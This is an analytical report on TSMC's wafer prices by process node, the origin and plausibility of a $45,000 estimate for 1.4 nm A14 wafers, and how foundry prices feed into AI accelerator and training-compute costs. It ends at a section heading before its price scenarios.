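# TSMC's 1.4-nanometre wafer price and the future cost of frontier AI compute

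## Wafers, process nodes and AI chips

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), based in Hsinchu, Taiwan, makes chips that other companies design, including most of the advanced chips used to train and run AI models. It charges by the wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across that carries many chips. The price of a wafer on its newest process has risen about tenfold since the generation it introduced in 2011. An unofficial but widely repeated estimate puts the price of a wafer on its coming 1.4-nanometre process, A14, at $45,000. How much of the increase reaches frontier AI developers depends on the steps between the wafer and the trained model.

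### How a foundry makes a wafer

A foundry is a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. It builds the circuits up in layers on a wafer, a thin, polished slice of very pure silicon. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes how the foundry makes each layer. Machines deposit a thin film of material on the wafer and cover it with photoresist, a coating that reacts to light. A lithography machine then shines ultraviolet light through a reticle, a plate that holds the pattern for one layer, and its lenses or mirrors shrink that pattern onto the resist. In the more common type of resist, the exposed areas become soluble, so the foundry can wash them away and etch the pattern into the wafer. Where the design calls for transistors, which are the chip's electrical switches, the foundry fires ions into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity.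 It then strips off the remaining resist and begins the next layer.

A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, which must all line up to within nanometres, according to *How microchips are made* by ASML, the Dutch company that builds the lithography machines. The layers with the smallest features need extreme ultraviolet light, while the coarser ones use an older kind of machine. Li counts thousands of steps, which can take more than three months.

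The cost of processing a wafer depends mostly on the number and difficulty of these steps, and very little on whether the pattern contains fifty large chips or five thousand small ones. Foundries therefore quote a price per wafer and leave the number of chips to the customer. The customer is usually a "fabless" company such as Nvidia, AMD or Qualcomm, which designs chips but owns no factory. The quoted price covers a finished wafer with the customer's circuits on it. The customer usually pays separately for packaging and for the set of reticles, a one-off charge for each design. It also bears the large cost of its own engineers' design work.

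A saw cuts the finished wafer into rectangular pieces, or dies. Li notes that some wafers hold thousands of them and others only a few dozen. The big dies in AI chips put their wafers in the second group. Not every die works, since one speck of dust in the wrong place can ruin it. The share that does work is the yield, and a customer who pays by the wafer pays for the failures too:

cost per good die = wafer price ÷ (dies per wafer × yield)

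If a wafer cost $20,000 and held 60 dies, of which two thirds worked, each of the 40 good dies would cost $500. At the same wafer price, a higher yield would lower the cost per good die, and a larger die would raise it.

### Node names and dates

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. In TSMC's node names, N stands for nanometres and A for ångströms (tenths of a nanometre), so N2 is the "2 nm" node and its successor, A14, is the "1.4 nm" node. The number used to match the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches the current, but it no longer corresponds to any dimension on the chip. On N5, the "5 nm" node, neighbouring gates are 51 nanometres apart and the finest wires are 28 nanometres apart.

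TSMC (2025) promised that A14 would have just over 20% higher logic density than N2, meaning that just over 20% more logic transistors would fit in a given area. If the labels "2-nanometre" and "1.4-nanometre" described real lengths, each feature would shrink to half its area and twice as many transistors would fit on a wafer. Reading the labels as measurements therefore greatly overstates what a customer gains from a new wafer.

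TSMC gives the dates for nodes up to N2 in its list of technologies. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reported each node's share of the company's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

| Node | Class | Volume production | Share of wafer revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | 7 nm | 2018 | 10% |
| N5 | 5 nm | 2020 | 28% |
| N3 | 3 nm | 2022 | 33% |
| N2 | 2 nm | late 2025 | 8% |
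| A16 | 1.6 nm | around the end of 2026, or 2027 | none yet |
| A14 | 1.4 nm | 2028 (planned) | none yet |

Each row covers a family of processes. The N5 row, for example, includes N4, which TSMC describes as an enhanced version of N5. New nodes take over slowly. N2 had been in volume production for most of a year and still brought in only 8% of wafer revenue, while N5 and N3 together brought in 61%. Since N2 wafers cost more than older ones, they must have made up an even smaller share of the wafers sold. A record price on the newest node therefore applies, at first, to a small part of what TSMC sells.

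A16 is essentially N2P, an improved N2, with the power supply moved to the back of the wafer, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). This leaves more room for signal wiring on the front, which helps most in large chips that draw a lot of power. TSMC places A16 in its 2 nm family and reserves the phrase "full-node leap" for A14, so A16 isn't quite the separate generation between N2 and A14 that its name suggests.

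In April 2026 Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, said that A16 would be ready that year but that volume production would probably start in 2027, because the timing depends on customers' products. IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), a Chinese report on a TSMC forum in Munich, put the start of mass production around the end of 2026 and the first chips about a year later. On either account, A16 accelerators are unlikely to be available much before the end of 2027.

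TSMC has kept the same schedule for A14 since announcing it in April 2025. C.C. Wei, the company's chairman and chief executive, repeated it on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), with risk production (early wafers made before the process is proven in volume) in 2027 and volume production in 2028. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reported that Wei gave the same two years in October.

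The biggest AI chips may not use A14 at all. Tom's Hardware divides TSMC's roadmap into two lines. One consists of N2, A14 and A13, a slightly smaller version of A14, and serves phones and other consumer devices, whose makers watch costs closely. The other consists of A16 and A12, which deliver power from the back of the chip, and serves AI and other data-centre chips. TSMC plans A12, the version of A14 with this feature, for 2029. Nvidia will reportedly be the first customer for A16, with its Feynman generation of chips.

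The division is not strict, though. Wei told analysts in July that A14 was drawing strong interest for AI as well as for smartphones, and IT之家 reported a rumour that AMD was considering it for server processors. It seems best to treat a price for A14 as a guide to what AI chipmakers will pay per wafer around the end of the decade. An A12 wafer would presumably cost more because its back needs extra processing.

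### The parts of an accelerator

An accelerator is a chip package built for AI computation. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another example. Its logic dies do the arithmetic. TSMC makes these dies for most of the companies that design accelerators, using N5, N3 or, in time, A16 wafers.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the logic dies. It consists of stacks of memory chips that hold the data the logic dies are working on and deliver it quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. They use their own factories and processes, so a higher TSMC wafer price leaves most of the cost of memory unchanged. The exception is the bottom die of an HBM stack, which is a logic chip. TSMC (2025) offered to make that die for the HBM4 generation on its N12 or N3 processes.

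TSMC packages logic dies with HBM using CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), which mounts them close together on a shared base with very fine wiring. Engineers measure these packages in reticles. One reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can expose in a single shot, a little over 800 square millimetres. No ordinary die can be larger than that, so designers who want a more powerful accelerator put several dies in one package. 张 reported in October 2026 that TSMC was already producing five-reticle packages and was developing sizes of nine and fourteen. According to TSMC in 2025, a 9.5-reticle package has room for 12 or more stacks of HBM.

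Growing packages complicate comparisons of accelerator prices over time. An accelerator made in 2028 may contain several times as much silicon and memory as one made in 2022, so it would cost more even if wafer prices had not risen. Measuring what a buyer gets for the money requires comparing the accelerator's price with the computation it performs.

Nvidia and AMD buy wafers and packaging from TSMC and HBM from the memory makers, then sell the finished accelerators at prices that also cover design, software and profit. The buyers are mainly cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which Wei calls TSMC's "customers' customers". AI developers either rent computing time from the cloud companies or buy accelerators themselves. Google designs its own TPUs with help from Broadcom, another chip company, and runs many of them in its own data centres, so it does not pay Nvidia's profit margin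 on those chips.

### From the wafer price to training compute

AI developers count computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers of the kind that can have a fractional part. An accelerator's speed is a number of FLOP per second. Training is the process of adjusting a model's internal numbers on large amounts of data until it performs well, and training compute is the total number of FLOP that this takes:

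training compute = number of accelerators × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that accelerators reach in practice, given the time they spend waiting for data and for one another. For example, 10,000 accelerators with a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, running at 40% utilisation for 100 days, perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total.

A wafer price reaches that total through a chain of seven quantities:

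1. The wafer price, which TSMC charges for one processed wafer.
2. The cost per good die, which depends on the wafer price, the size of the die and the yield.
3. The accelerator's cost, which adds HBM, packaging and testing to the good logic dies.
4. The accelerator's price, which adds the designer's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of production.
5. The price per unit of computation, which sets the accelerator's price against its speed. Turned upside down, this is price-performance: FLOP per second per dollar.
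6. The cost of a training run, which also includes servers, networks, buildings and electricity.
7. The growth of training compute, which depends on how fast developers' budgets grow and on how many accelerators they can get.

Pass-through is how much of a rise in an input's cost appears in the product's price. It can be small between wafers and AI accelerators, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a new node's wafers cost 50% more and hold 20% more transistors, each transistor costs 25% more (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25). Suppose an accelerator sells for $100, of which $10 pays for logic wafers, $15 pays for everything else in the package, and $75 is gross margin. A new accelerator with the same number of transistors would cost $2.50 more to make. If the designer passes on only that amount, the 50% rise in the wafer price raises the accelerator's price by 2.5%.

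The designer might instead keep its gross margin at 75%. Production cost has risen from $25 to $27.50, so the price would have to rise from $100 to $110. This 10% increase is four times as large as in the previous case, for the same wafer. Pass-through therefore depends as much on how chip designers set prices as on what goes into the package. A designer with a high margin can absorb a cost increase or raise the price by several times that amount in dollars.

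Higher speed lowers the cost of computation. According to Wei's figures, A14 should run 10 to 15% faster than N2 at the same power. An accelerator that costs 10% more and runs 10% faster delivers computation at the same cost per operation. Designers also find improvements that don't depend on the node, such as circuits that perform more operations per second by using shorter, less precise numbers. However, a poor yield on a new process would raise the cost of each good die by more than the increase in wafer price alone.

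The supply of wafers can affect AI as well as their price. In October 2026 Wei said that demand still far exceeded what TSMC could make and that customers kept raising their orders, 郑 reported. Such a shortage can limit the growth of training compute even when developers are willing to pay more for each wafer.

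## What TSMC has charged per wafer, from 90 nm to 2 nm

TSMC keeps its wafer prices private. Public estimates come from leaks to the trade press and from analysts who rely on supply-chain contacts or TSMC's accounts. These estimates agree on the broad price trend since the 90 nm node of 2004, but they can differ by 25% or more for a single node.

### Reported prices by node

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* lists rumoured prices per wafer from $2,000 at 90 nm to $30,000 at N2, plus $45,000 for A16, which was not yet in production. Its prices up to N5 are identical to those in another Tom's Hardware article, *TSMC Will Reportedly Charge $20,000 Per 3nm Wafer*. That article reprinted figures that DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, reported when N3 was new, so the two lists count as one source.

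In its 2020 report *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used TSMC's financial releases to model a foundry's costs. It estimated prices of $9,346 for an N7 wafer and $16,988 for an N5 wafer, both within 7% of the DigiTimes figures. Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, noted that several articles on the subject that autumn all quoted CSET's estimates. Press reports of wafer prices may therefore agree only because they share a source.

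Ben Bajarin, an analyst at the research firm Creative Strategies, estimated that the price Apple paid per wafer rose from $5,000 for the 28 nm A7 chip to $18,000 for the 3 nm A17 and A18 Pro, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's wafer pricing now $18,000 for a 3nm wafer*. Bajarin took the figures from another company's supply-chain report and checked some of them with his own contacts. He also gave a cost per square millimetre, which rose from $0.07 to $0.25. This is the wafer price divided by the area of the whole wafer, about 70,700 square millimetres, so it does not account for dies that fail.

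Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, converts TSMC's revenue into a number of wafers by assuming median prices of $17,500 per wafer for 5 nm, $18,500 for 4 nm and $20,000 for 3 nm.

The highest reported prices for 3 nm wafers date from October 2025. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) relayed a report that 3 nm wafers were selling for $25,000 to $27,000 and N2 wafers for about $30,000. TechNode (2025) published the same figures a day later, probably from the same source.

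| Node | Year in the list | Price in the list | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | $2,000 | |
| 40 nm | 2008 | $2,600 | |
| 28 nm | 2014 | $3,000 | Bajarin, in Tom's Hardware: $5,000 |
| N10 | 2016 | $6,000 | |
| N7 | 2018 | $10,000 | CSET: $9,346 |
| N5 | 2020 | $16,000 | CSET: $16,988; Epoch AI: $17,500 |
| N3 | 2022 | $18,000–20,000 | Bajarin, in Tom's Hardware: $18,000; Epoch AI: $20,000; TrendForce, October 2025: $25,000–27,000 |
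| N2 | 2025 | $30,000 | TrendForce and TechNode: about $30,000 |

TechInsights' newer model, *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026), estimates prices for N5, N3 and N2 from the bottom up, using TechInsights' own cost data and TSMC's filings. For N5, TechInsights projects quarterly prices to 2035, with separate figures for wafers made in Taiwan and the United States. TechInsights sells its detailed analyses to subscribers, but confirms in its public summary that TSMC now raises prices every year.

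### Why the estimates differ

Each customer negotiates its own price, which, according to Tom's Hardware, depends on how many wafers it buys and how many of them are on the newest nodes. Apple buys the most wafers on those nodes, and industry observers think it pays less than its peers. This would explain why Bajarin's figure for 3 nm is at the bottom of the range.

Tom's Hardware reported a rumour that Apple alone pays per chip rather than per wafer, which would leave TSMC to bear the cost of failed dies. TSMC may compensate its other customers if the yield falls 10 to 15% short of its target. Two customers quoted the same wafer price could therefore pay quite different amounts for each working chip.

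An average selling price also differs from a quote. The figures leaked to the press are usually base prices, and Tom's Hardware warned that large contracts may be cheaper. An average includes those contracts, so it should be lower than the quotes.

The price of a wafer also depends on where TSMC makes it. AMD, which buys wafers from TSMC's factory in Arizona, said they cost 5 to 20% more than equivalent wafers from Taiwan, and TrendForce cited industry sources who put the premium on 4 nm wafers as high as 30%. On AMD's figures, a 4 nm wafer that costs $20,000 in Taiwan would cost $21,000 to $24,000 in Arizona.

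### A check against TSMC's revenue

TSMC publishes its revenue and the number of wafers it ships, which together give an average price per wafer. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's average wafer price jumped 22% in one year* reported that in the fourth quarter of 2023 TSMC took in $19.62 billion and shipped 2.957 million wafers, counting smaller ones as fractions of a 300 mm wafer. That comes to about $6,600 a wafer, a third of what an N3 wafer cost and well under half the price of an N5 wafer.

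The average is so low because most of the wafers TSMC sells are made on old nodes. Its revenue for the quarter included about $2.9 billion from N3, $6.9 billion from N5 and $3.3 billion from N7. Dividing each amount by the price in the list ($20,000, $16,000 and $10,000) gives roughly 147,000 N3 wafers, 429,000 N5 wafers and 334,000 N7 wafers. These 910,000 wafers would account for 31% of the total and 67% of the revenue.

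The other two million or so wafers then account for the remaining $6.5 billion, or about $3,200 each. This is close to the $3,000 listed for 28 nm, so the reported prices fit TSMC's accounts reasonably well.

The check can detect only large errors. If the true prices of N3, N5 and N7 were all 20% lower, the older wafers would average about $3,600, which is still believable. If they were half the reported prices, the older wafers would average $5,700, nearly twice the 28 nm price. The true averages are also somewhat lower than calculated, because some of the revenue counted as payment for wafers comes from packaging and reticles.

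### How fast prices have risen

The annual growth rate between two nodes is:

annual growth = (later price ÷ earlier price)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

The wafer price in the list rises by half in the 10 years from 90 nm to 28 nm (4% a year), then tenfold in the 11 years from 28 nm to N2 (23% a year).

Much of the contrast depends on one date. The list puts 28 nm in 2014, but TSMC introduced it in 2011. Moving the date changes the growth rates on both sides of it:

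| Period | Price multiplied by | Annual growth, dates as listed | Annual growth, 28 nm in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm to 28 nm | 1.5 | 4% | 6% |
| 28 nm to N7 | 3.3 | 35% | 19% |
| N7 to N2 | 3 | 17% | 17% |
| 28 nm to N2 | 10 | 23% | 18% |
| 90 nm to N2 | 15 | 14% | 14% |

With the earlier date, prices after 28 nm grow at an almost steady rate, 19% a year up to N7 and 17% a year from N7 to N2. The burst of 35% a year between 2014 and 2018 disappears. Prices still rise about three times as fast after 28 nm as before it.

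A harder problem is that the older prices may not be launch prices. Tom's Hardware introduced the DigiTimes figures as "current prices". If that is right, $2,000 is what a 90 nm wafer cost when N3 was new, and 2004 is only the year the 90 nm node came out.

TSMC's average wafer price supports this reading. According to Shilov's *TSMC's average wafer prices increased by over 15% each year since 2019*, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that the average rose by just $32 between 2005 and 2019, and then by 133% in six years, or 15.2% a year. The average was $5,384 in late 2022. Working back at 15.2% a year gives a little over $3,000 for 2019, and therefore about the same for 2005. A wafer on the newest node should cost more than the average wafer, so a 90 nm wafer very probably cost more than $3,000, not $2,000, when that node was new.

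The same objection applies to 28 nm. If $3,000 is the price of an ageing process, comparing it with the price of a wafer on the new N2 process exaggerates the increase. Bajarin's $5,000 for 28 nm in 2013 would make the rise sixfold, or 16% a year, instead of tenfold. But Samsung made Apple's A7, and Apple moved to TSMC only with its next phone chip, so the $5,000 may be Samsung's price or an estimate of what TSMC would have charged.

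A sixfold rise from 2011 works out to 14% a year, and a tenfold rise to 18%. A figure in this range is easier to defend than 23%. None of these rates is adjusted for inflation, which accounts for part of the growth.

### Rises within a node

The flat average wafer price between 2005 and 2019 also suggests that wafers used to get cheaper as their node aged. TSMC kept adding more expensive nodes over those years, so the average could stay level only if prices on existing nodes fell.

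TSMC's customers now pay more. TechPowerUp reported that TSMC had warned them of a 5 to 8% rise for early 2023. The 4 and 5 nm nodes, on which Nvidia and AMD made many of their chips, then became more expensive again. According to Heise's *Many chips become more expensive*, the investment bank Morgan Stanley and Taiwanese media expected the price of these wafers to rise from $18,000 to about $20,000 by the end of 2025. TechPowerUp reported that the new price was 25% more than some customers had paid in early 2021, which implies that they paid about $16,000 then, the figure in the list for N5.

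The price of a 3 nm wafer is less clear. Morgan Stanley expected a rise of only 4% in 2025 from a base of $20,000 or more, which would have brought the price to around $21,000. By October, reports put it at $25,000 to $27,000. Newer versions of the process may explain much of the gap, since the higher figure covers improved variants such as N3P. According to Sohail's *Qualcomm, MediaTek Have Reportedly Paid TSMC Up To 24 Percent More*, MediaTek reportedly paid up to 24% more for N3P. A 24% increase would bring a $20,000 wafer to $24,800. Beebom put Qualcomm's increase at 16% and reported a further 15% rise on 3 nm, which it calculated as $3,000 on a $20,000 wafer.

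The range affects any estimate of TSMC's wafer output that is based on a wafer price. Epoch AI puts the 95th percentile for the 3 nm price at $22,000, below the entire October range. If the true price is $26,000 rather than $20,000, the same revenue corresponds to 23% fewer wafers.

The price of N3 also affects how much more customers pay to move to N2. At $30,000, N2 costs 50% more than N3 at $20,000, as some early forecasts predicted, but only 11 to 20% more than N3 at $25,000 to $27,000. Customers moving to N2 in late 2025 faced the smaller increase because N3's price had risen.

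TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Flags 3–5% Price Hikes for Sub-5nm in 2026* (2025) described a plan to raise prices on the 5, 4, 3 and 2 nm nodes by an average of 3 to 5% a year for four consecutive years, starting in January 2026. Compounded, the rises total 13 to 22%, so a $30,000 N2 wafer would cost about $34,000 to $36,000 by 2029. Another newspaper cited by TrendForce gave a range of 3 to 10% for 2026 alone, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* also reported rises of up to 10%.

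### The increases for 2027

The modest four-year plan did not last long. In June 2026 Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* reported price increases "deeper and broader than previously expected". The increases extended to 7 nm, the oldest node TSMC counts as advanced. Advanced nodes brought in 74% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

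In July, the Japanese business publication Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC would raise base prices by 5 to 10% at the start of 2027, with talks focused on 7 nm and smaller nodes, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*. Customers who ordered more than they had originally projected would pay another 10 to 15% on the extra wafers. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*, described this premium as a charge for additional capacity for high-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators.

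The premium could add more to AI companies' costs than the base increase does. Ignoring any rise during 2026, the base increase would bring the price of a 3 nm wafer from $26,000, the middle of the October 2025 range, to between $27,300 and $28,600. If TSMC adds the premium to the new base price, an extra wafer would cost about $30,000 to $32,900, at least as much as an N2 wafer reportedly cost in 2025. A company whose need for chips keeps exceeding its forecasts would pay that rate on a growing part of its order.

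TSMC neither confirmed nor denied the details, telling Reuters that it does not comment on pricing, according to The Standard's *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10 percent in 2027*. Sohail (2026), in *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027*, reports that a spokesperson described the company's pricing as "strategic, not opportunistic". Sohail also reports that C.C. Wei had said in June that TSMC would not copy the memory makers' steep increases, though customers would still feel a rise of 5 to 10%. Nikkei's report did not specify whether the increase applied to N2.

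Later reports put the increases higher. In October 2026, 金融界's *再涨价！消息称台积电先进晶圆价格2027Q1拟计划再上调6%~8%* (2026) carried a story from the Korean outlet ddaily that TSMC planned to raise the price of its most advanced wafers by 6 to 8% in the first quarter of 2027, on top of a 10 to 20% rise it had already decided on. Together, the two would raise prices by 17 to 30%. The 10 to 20% rise is about twice Nikkei's base increase, though it may already include some of the premium on extra orders. The story deserves less weight than Nikkei's because it rests on unnamed industry sources and reached 金融界 through another Chinese site.

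In November TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported that foundries, including TSMC, were notifying Taiwanese chip designers of price rises of 10% to more than 20%. It also cited TrendForce's forecast that prices would rise 5 to 20% across the industry, with the sharpest increases on 200 mm wafers, which foundries use mostly for older and simpler chips. The November figures are therefore a poor guide to what Nvidia or Google will pay for N3 or N2. TechSpot also relayed a report that TSMC had begun setting a credit limit for each customer and demanding cash for any part of an order above it.

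### Mature nodes

Until 2026, prices on mature nodes moved differently from those on advanced nodes. When TSMC was raising its 4 and 5 nm prices for 2025, TechPowerUp reported that 16 nm prices were unlikely to rise because there was enough capacity. In October 2025, TrendForce described the advanced nodes as full and the older ones as underused.

By July 2026 that had changed. TechNode's *TSMC to raise mature-node foundry prices starting January 2027* (2026) reported that chip designers had received notices of higher prices on mature nodes, with the amount varying by customer. An economist at the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research explained that TSMC was moving capacity to advanced nodes, leaving less for mature ones. Nikkei put the increase at up to 10% for 28, 16 and 12 nm.

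These price increases on mature wafers are small in dollars. A 10% increase on a $3,000 wafer adds $300, while a 5% increase on a $30,000 wafer adds $1,500. The mature-wafer increases affect accelerators least, because AI systems use these wafers mainly for supporting parts, such as power-regulation chips.

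## The $45,000 estimate for a 1.4 nm wafer

TSMC has published A14's speed, power use, density and timetable, but not its price. The estimate of $45,000 per wafer comes from a Taiwanese newspaper article from mid-2025, and English-language outlets disagree about which process the article meant. The figure is still plausible for 2028, partly because wafer prices have since risen faster than TSMC's customers expected.

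### What TSMC has announced about A14

A14 is TSMC's second generation of nanosheet transistors, after N2. In a nanosheet transistor the gate wraps around thin sheets of silicon, which gives it better control of the current. TSMC has given three sets of figures for the improvement:

| Date | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | N2 | up to 15% higher | up to 30% lower | logic: more than 20% higher |
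| July 2026 | N2 | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | whole chip: close to 20% higher |
| November 2026 | N2P | 14% higher | 23% lower | logic: 23% higher |

A designer can make a chip about 14% faster, cut its power use by about a quarter, or get part of each gain, but cannot get both in full.

The November figures come from a TSMC forum in Munich, described in *台積電1.4奈米開放設計 2028量產* (黃, 2026). A 14% gain over N2P is slightly better than the same gain over the original N2. Some of the gain comes from A14's new library of standard circuit blocks, which includes small, fast "Boost Cells" for the circuits that limit a chip's speed and low-power cells for the rest. 黃 also reports a 50% improvement in energy efficiency over a baseline version of N2P. A 23% cut in power corresponds to only 30% more computation per unit of energy (1 ÷ 0.77), so the 50% figure probably depends a good deal on the choice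 of baseline.

TSMC will present a technical paper on A14 in San Francisco on 12 December 2026. According to IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026), the paper repeats the July figures and reports an SRAM cell of less than 0.017 square micrometres, the smallest yet. SRAM is the fast memory built into logic dies.

Development seems to be going well. On TSMC's July 2026 earnings call, C.C. Wei said a test chip had reached close to 90% device performance, and that close to 90% of its 256-megabit SRAM arrays worked. An accelerator's logic dies are far larger than a test array, so their yield will be lower at first. At the Munich forum, TSMC announced version 0.9 of the design kit, the set of rules and component models that customers need to design a chip. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*, took this as a sign that the process was generally ready for design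 and production. TSMC has also validated complete sets of design software from Cadence and Synopsys.

TSMC publicly plans risk production in 2027 and volume production in 2028. 黃 places both in the second half of those years. Outside analysts expect volume production sooner. DIGITIMES's *預估台積電A14於1H28量產 同年產能為英特爾14A 7.5倍以上* (2026) forecasts the first half of 2028, with Apple among the first customers, based on construction progress and supply-chain information. According to Gizchina's *Apple's 2028 iPhone could use a 1.4nm chip* (2026), the investment bank J.P. Morgan also expects the first half because of strong demand for AI chips.

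Two successors to A14, called A13 and A12, follow in 2029. A13 is an optical shrink, meaning TSMC prints the same design at 97% of its original width and height, which saves about 6% of the area. TSMC says A13's design rules are fully compatible with A14's, so customers can move to it quickly. A12 adds back-side power delivery.

### Where the $45,000 came from

In mid-2025 Taiwan's Commercial Times published an article on the cost of 2 nm chips. The newspaper belongs to the China Times group, and English-language outlets often credit its articles to "China Times". TechNode's summary of the article cites supply-chain sources and gives prices of $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer and "up to $45,000" for a wafer on the "next-generation 1.4nm process".

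Tom's Hardware translated the same passage differently, as saying that 2 nm wafers had reached $30,000 and "[more] advanced nodes" might reach $45,000. It took this to mean A16, reasoning that it was too early to discuss a price for A14, which was three years from production. A16 was due much sooner, and its back-side power delivery would explain a higher price. To add it, TSMC has to bond the finished wafer face-down to a blank one, grind the silicon down to a few micrometres and build a second set of wiring on the exposed side.

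The two outlets also disagreed about what the article's $725 million figure measured. TechNode described it as the cost of bringing the 2 nm process from research to mass production, and Tom's Hardware as the cost of developing a single 2 nm chip. TechNode's version cannot be right, since TSMC spent $15.7 billion on factories and equipment in the second quarter of 2026 alone. If TechNode misreported that figure, it may also have added the name "1.4nm" to a passage that did not contain it. But Sohail, in *TSMC’s 1.4nm Process, Also Called Angstrom*, also took the article to mean 1.4 nm.

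AI chips will probably use A16 and later A12, and for them the two readings differ more in date than in price. If Tom's Hardware is right, AI chip designers could pay $45,000 per wafer as early as 2027. If TechNode is right, the estimate is for an A14 wafer in 2028, and A12 would presumably cost more a year later.

Both versions contain the words "up to". Foundry prices vary by customer, so the original estimate may have been the top of a range, such as the price for a small buyer. The $45,000 figure is also exactly 1.5 times $30,000, and N2 was rumoured at the time to cost 1.5 times as much as N3. Someone in the supply chain may have extrapolated the figure by applying the same mark-up again, rather than leaking a quoted price.

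### Later repetitions

The qualifications disappeared as the number spread. Sohail wrote that the cost "may reach" $45,000, but the article's headline said each wafer "will cost" that much. By October 2026, Gizchina had changed this to an estimate of "about $45,000". Gizchina credited DIGITIMES for the N2 price and J.P. Morgan for the production date, but named no source for the A14 price.

The articles that give the $45,000 figure therefore all rely on one estimate, made by unnamed people about three years before A14's volume production. The later articles don't add a second source, a price quoted to a customer or a calculation from costs. TechInsights calculates wafer prices from costs, but its 2026 series covers only 5, 3 and 2 nm.

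TSMC has not confirmed the figure either. Its April 2025 announcement of A14 did not include a price. When an analyst asked about pricing on the July 2026 call, Wei joked that "the higher, the better", then said that TSMC would not suddenly multiply its prices by four or five because its customers could not survive it. TSMC's chief financial officer had ruled out "fourfold, fivefold" increases a month earlier, according to *TSMC does not rule out price rises* (Constantin, 2026). Neither statement helps to choose between $38,000 and $55,000.

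### How the forecasts for N2 turned out

In October 2024, a year before production began, the same newspaper forecast that a 2 nm (N2) wafer would cost twice as much as a 4 or 5 nm wafer and perhaps more than $30,000, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Reportedly Set to Double in Price* (2024). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* noted that the usual expectation until then had been around $25,000.

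The dollar figure held up. DIGITIMES reported a record $30,000 in August 2025, and the October reports also gave about $30,000.

The comparisons with older nodes did not hold up. By the end of 2025 analysts expected 4 and 5 nm wafers to cost about $20,000, so N2 was about 50% more expensive, not twice the price. The rumoured 50% premium over 3 nm fell to 10 to 20% in a report TrendForce relayed in October 2025, because 3 nm wafers had become more expensive. 环球网's *台积电2纳米制程代工价格涨幅趋稳,较 3nm 高 10~20%* (2025) traced that report to the Taiwanese outlet 财讯快报 and presented it as good news for chip designers worried about costs, although N2 itself was no cheaper than expected.

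The $45,000 estimate for an A14 wafer deserves more weight than the "50% more than N2" often quoted with it. The percentage compares a 2028 price with a 2025 price, and N2 wafers will cost more than $30,000 in 2028 if TSMC keeps raising its prices every year.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this precedent. First, the N2 forecast was made one year ahead, whereas the A14 estimate was made three years ahead, and the earlier expectation of $25,000 for N2 was a sixth too low. The same proportional error would put A14 at $54,000 ($45,000 × 30 ÷ 25). Second, the $30,000 figure that seems to confirm the N2 forecast also comes from the trade press, whose sources may have been repeating the forecast.

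### What $45,000 would mean in 2028

The estimate of $45,000 in 2028 is 50% above the 2025 price of $30,000 for an N2 wafer, but it roughly continues the recent trend. It implies a rise of 14% a year. Newest-node prices rose 13% a year between N5 and N2, from $16,000 in 2020 to $30,000 in 2025, and 17% a year between N7 and N2.

If A14 enters volume production in the first half of 2028, as DIGITIMES and J.P. Morgan expect, it will follow N2 by only about two and a half years. The wafer price would then have grown 18% a year, slightly faster than it did from N7 to N2.

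A customer choosing a process in 2028 will compare A14 with what N2 costs then. The premium at $45,000 depends heavily on how fast N2 prices rise in the meantime:

| Annual rise in N2's price from 2025 | N2 wafer in 2028 | Extra cost of A14 at $45,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $30,000 | 50% |
| 3% | $32,800 | 37% |
| 5% | $34,700 | 30% |
| 7% | $36,800 | 22% |
| 10% | $39,900 | 13% |

A rate of 7% a year is above the 3 to 5% that TSMC reportedly planned in 2025 and within the 5 to 10% range reported for 2027. 中央社's *日經亞洲：台積電2027漲晶片價格 基本漲幅5%至10%* (2026) attributed the 2027 increases to the rising costs of materials, equipment and overseas factories. The price of an N3 wafer rose faster, by 9% a year, from about $20,000 in 2022 to about $26,000 in 2025, though some of the rise reflects improved versions of the process.

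At 7% annual price growth, an A14 wafer would cost 22% more than an N2 wafer in 2028, about the same as its gain in density. The premium would be slightly above the 10 to 20% customers paid to move from 3 nm to N2.

### Low, middle and high prices

Three prices cover most of the plausible range for an A14 wafer in 2028. Each combines a growth rate for N2's price with a premium for A14:

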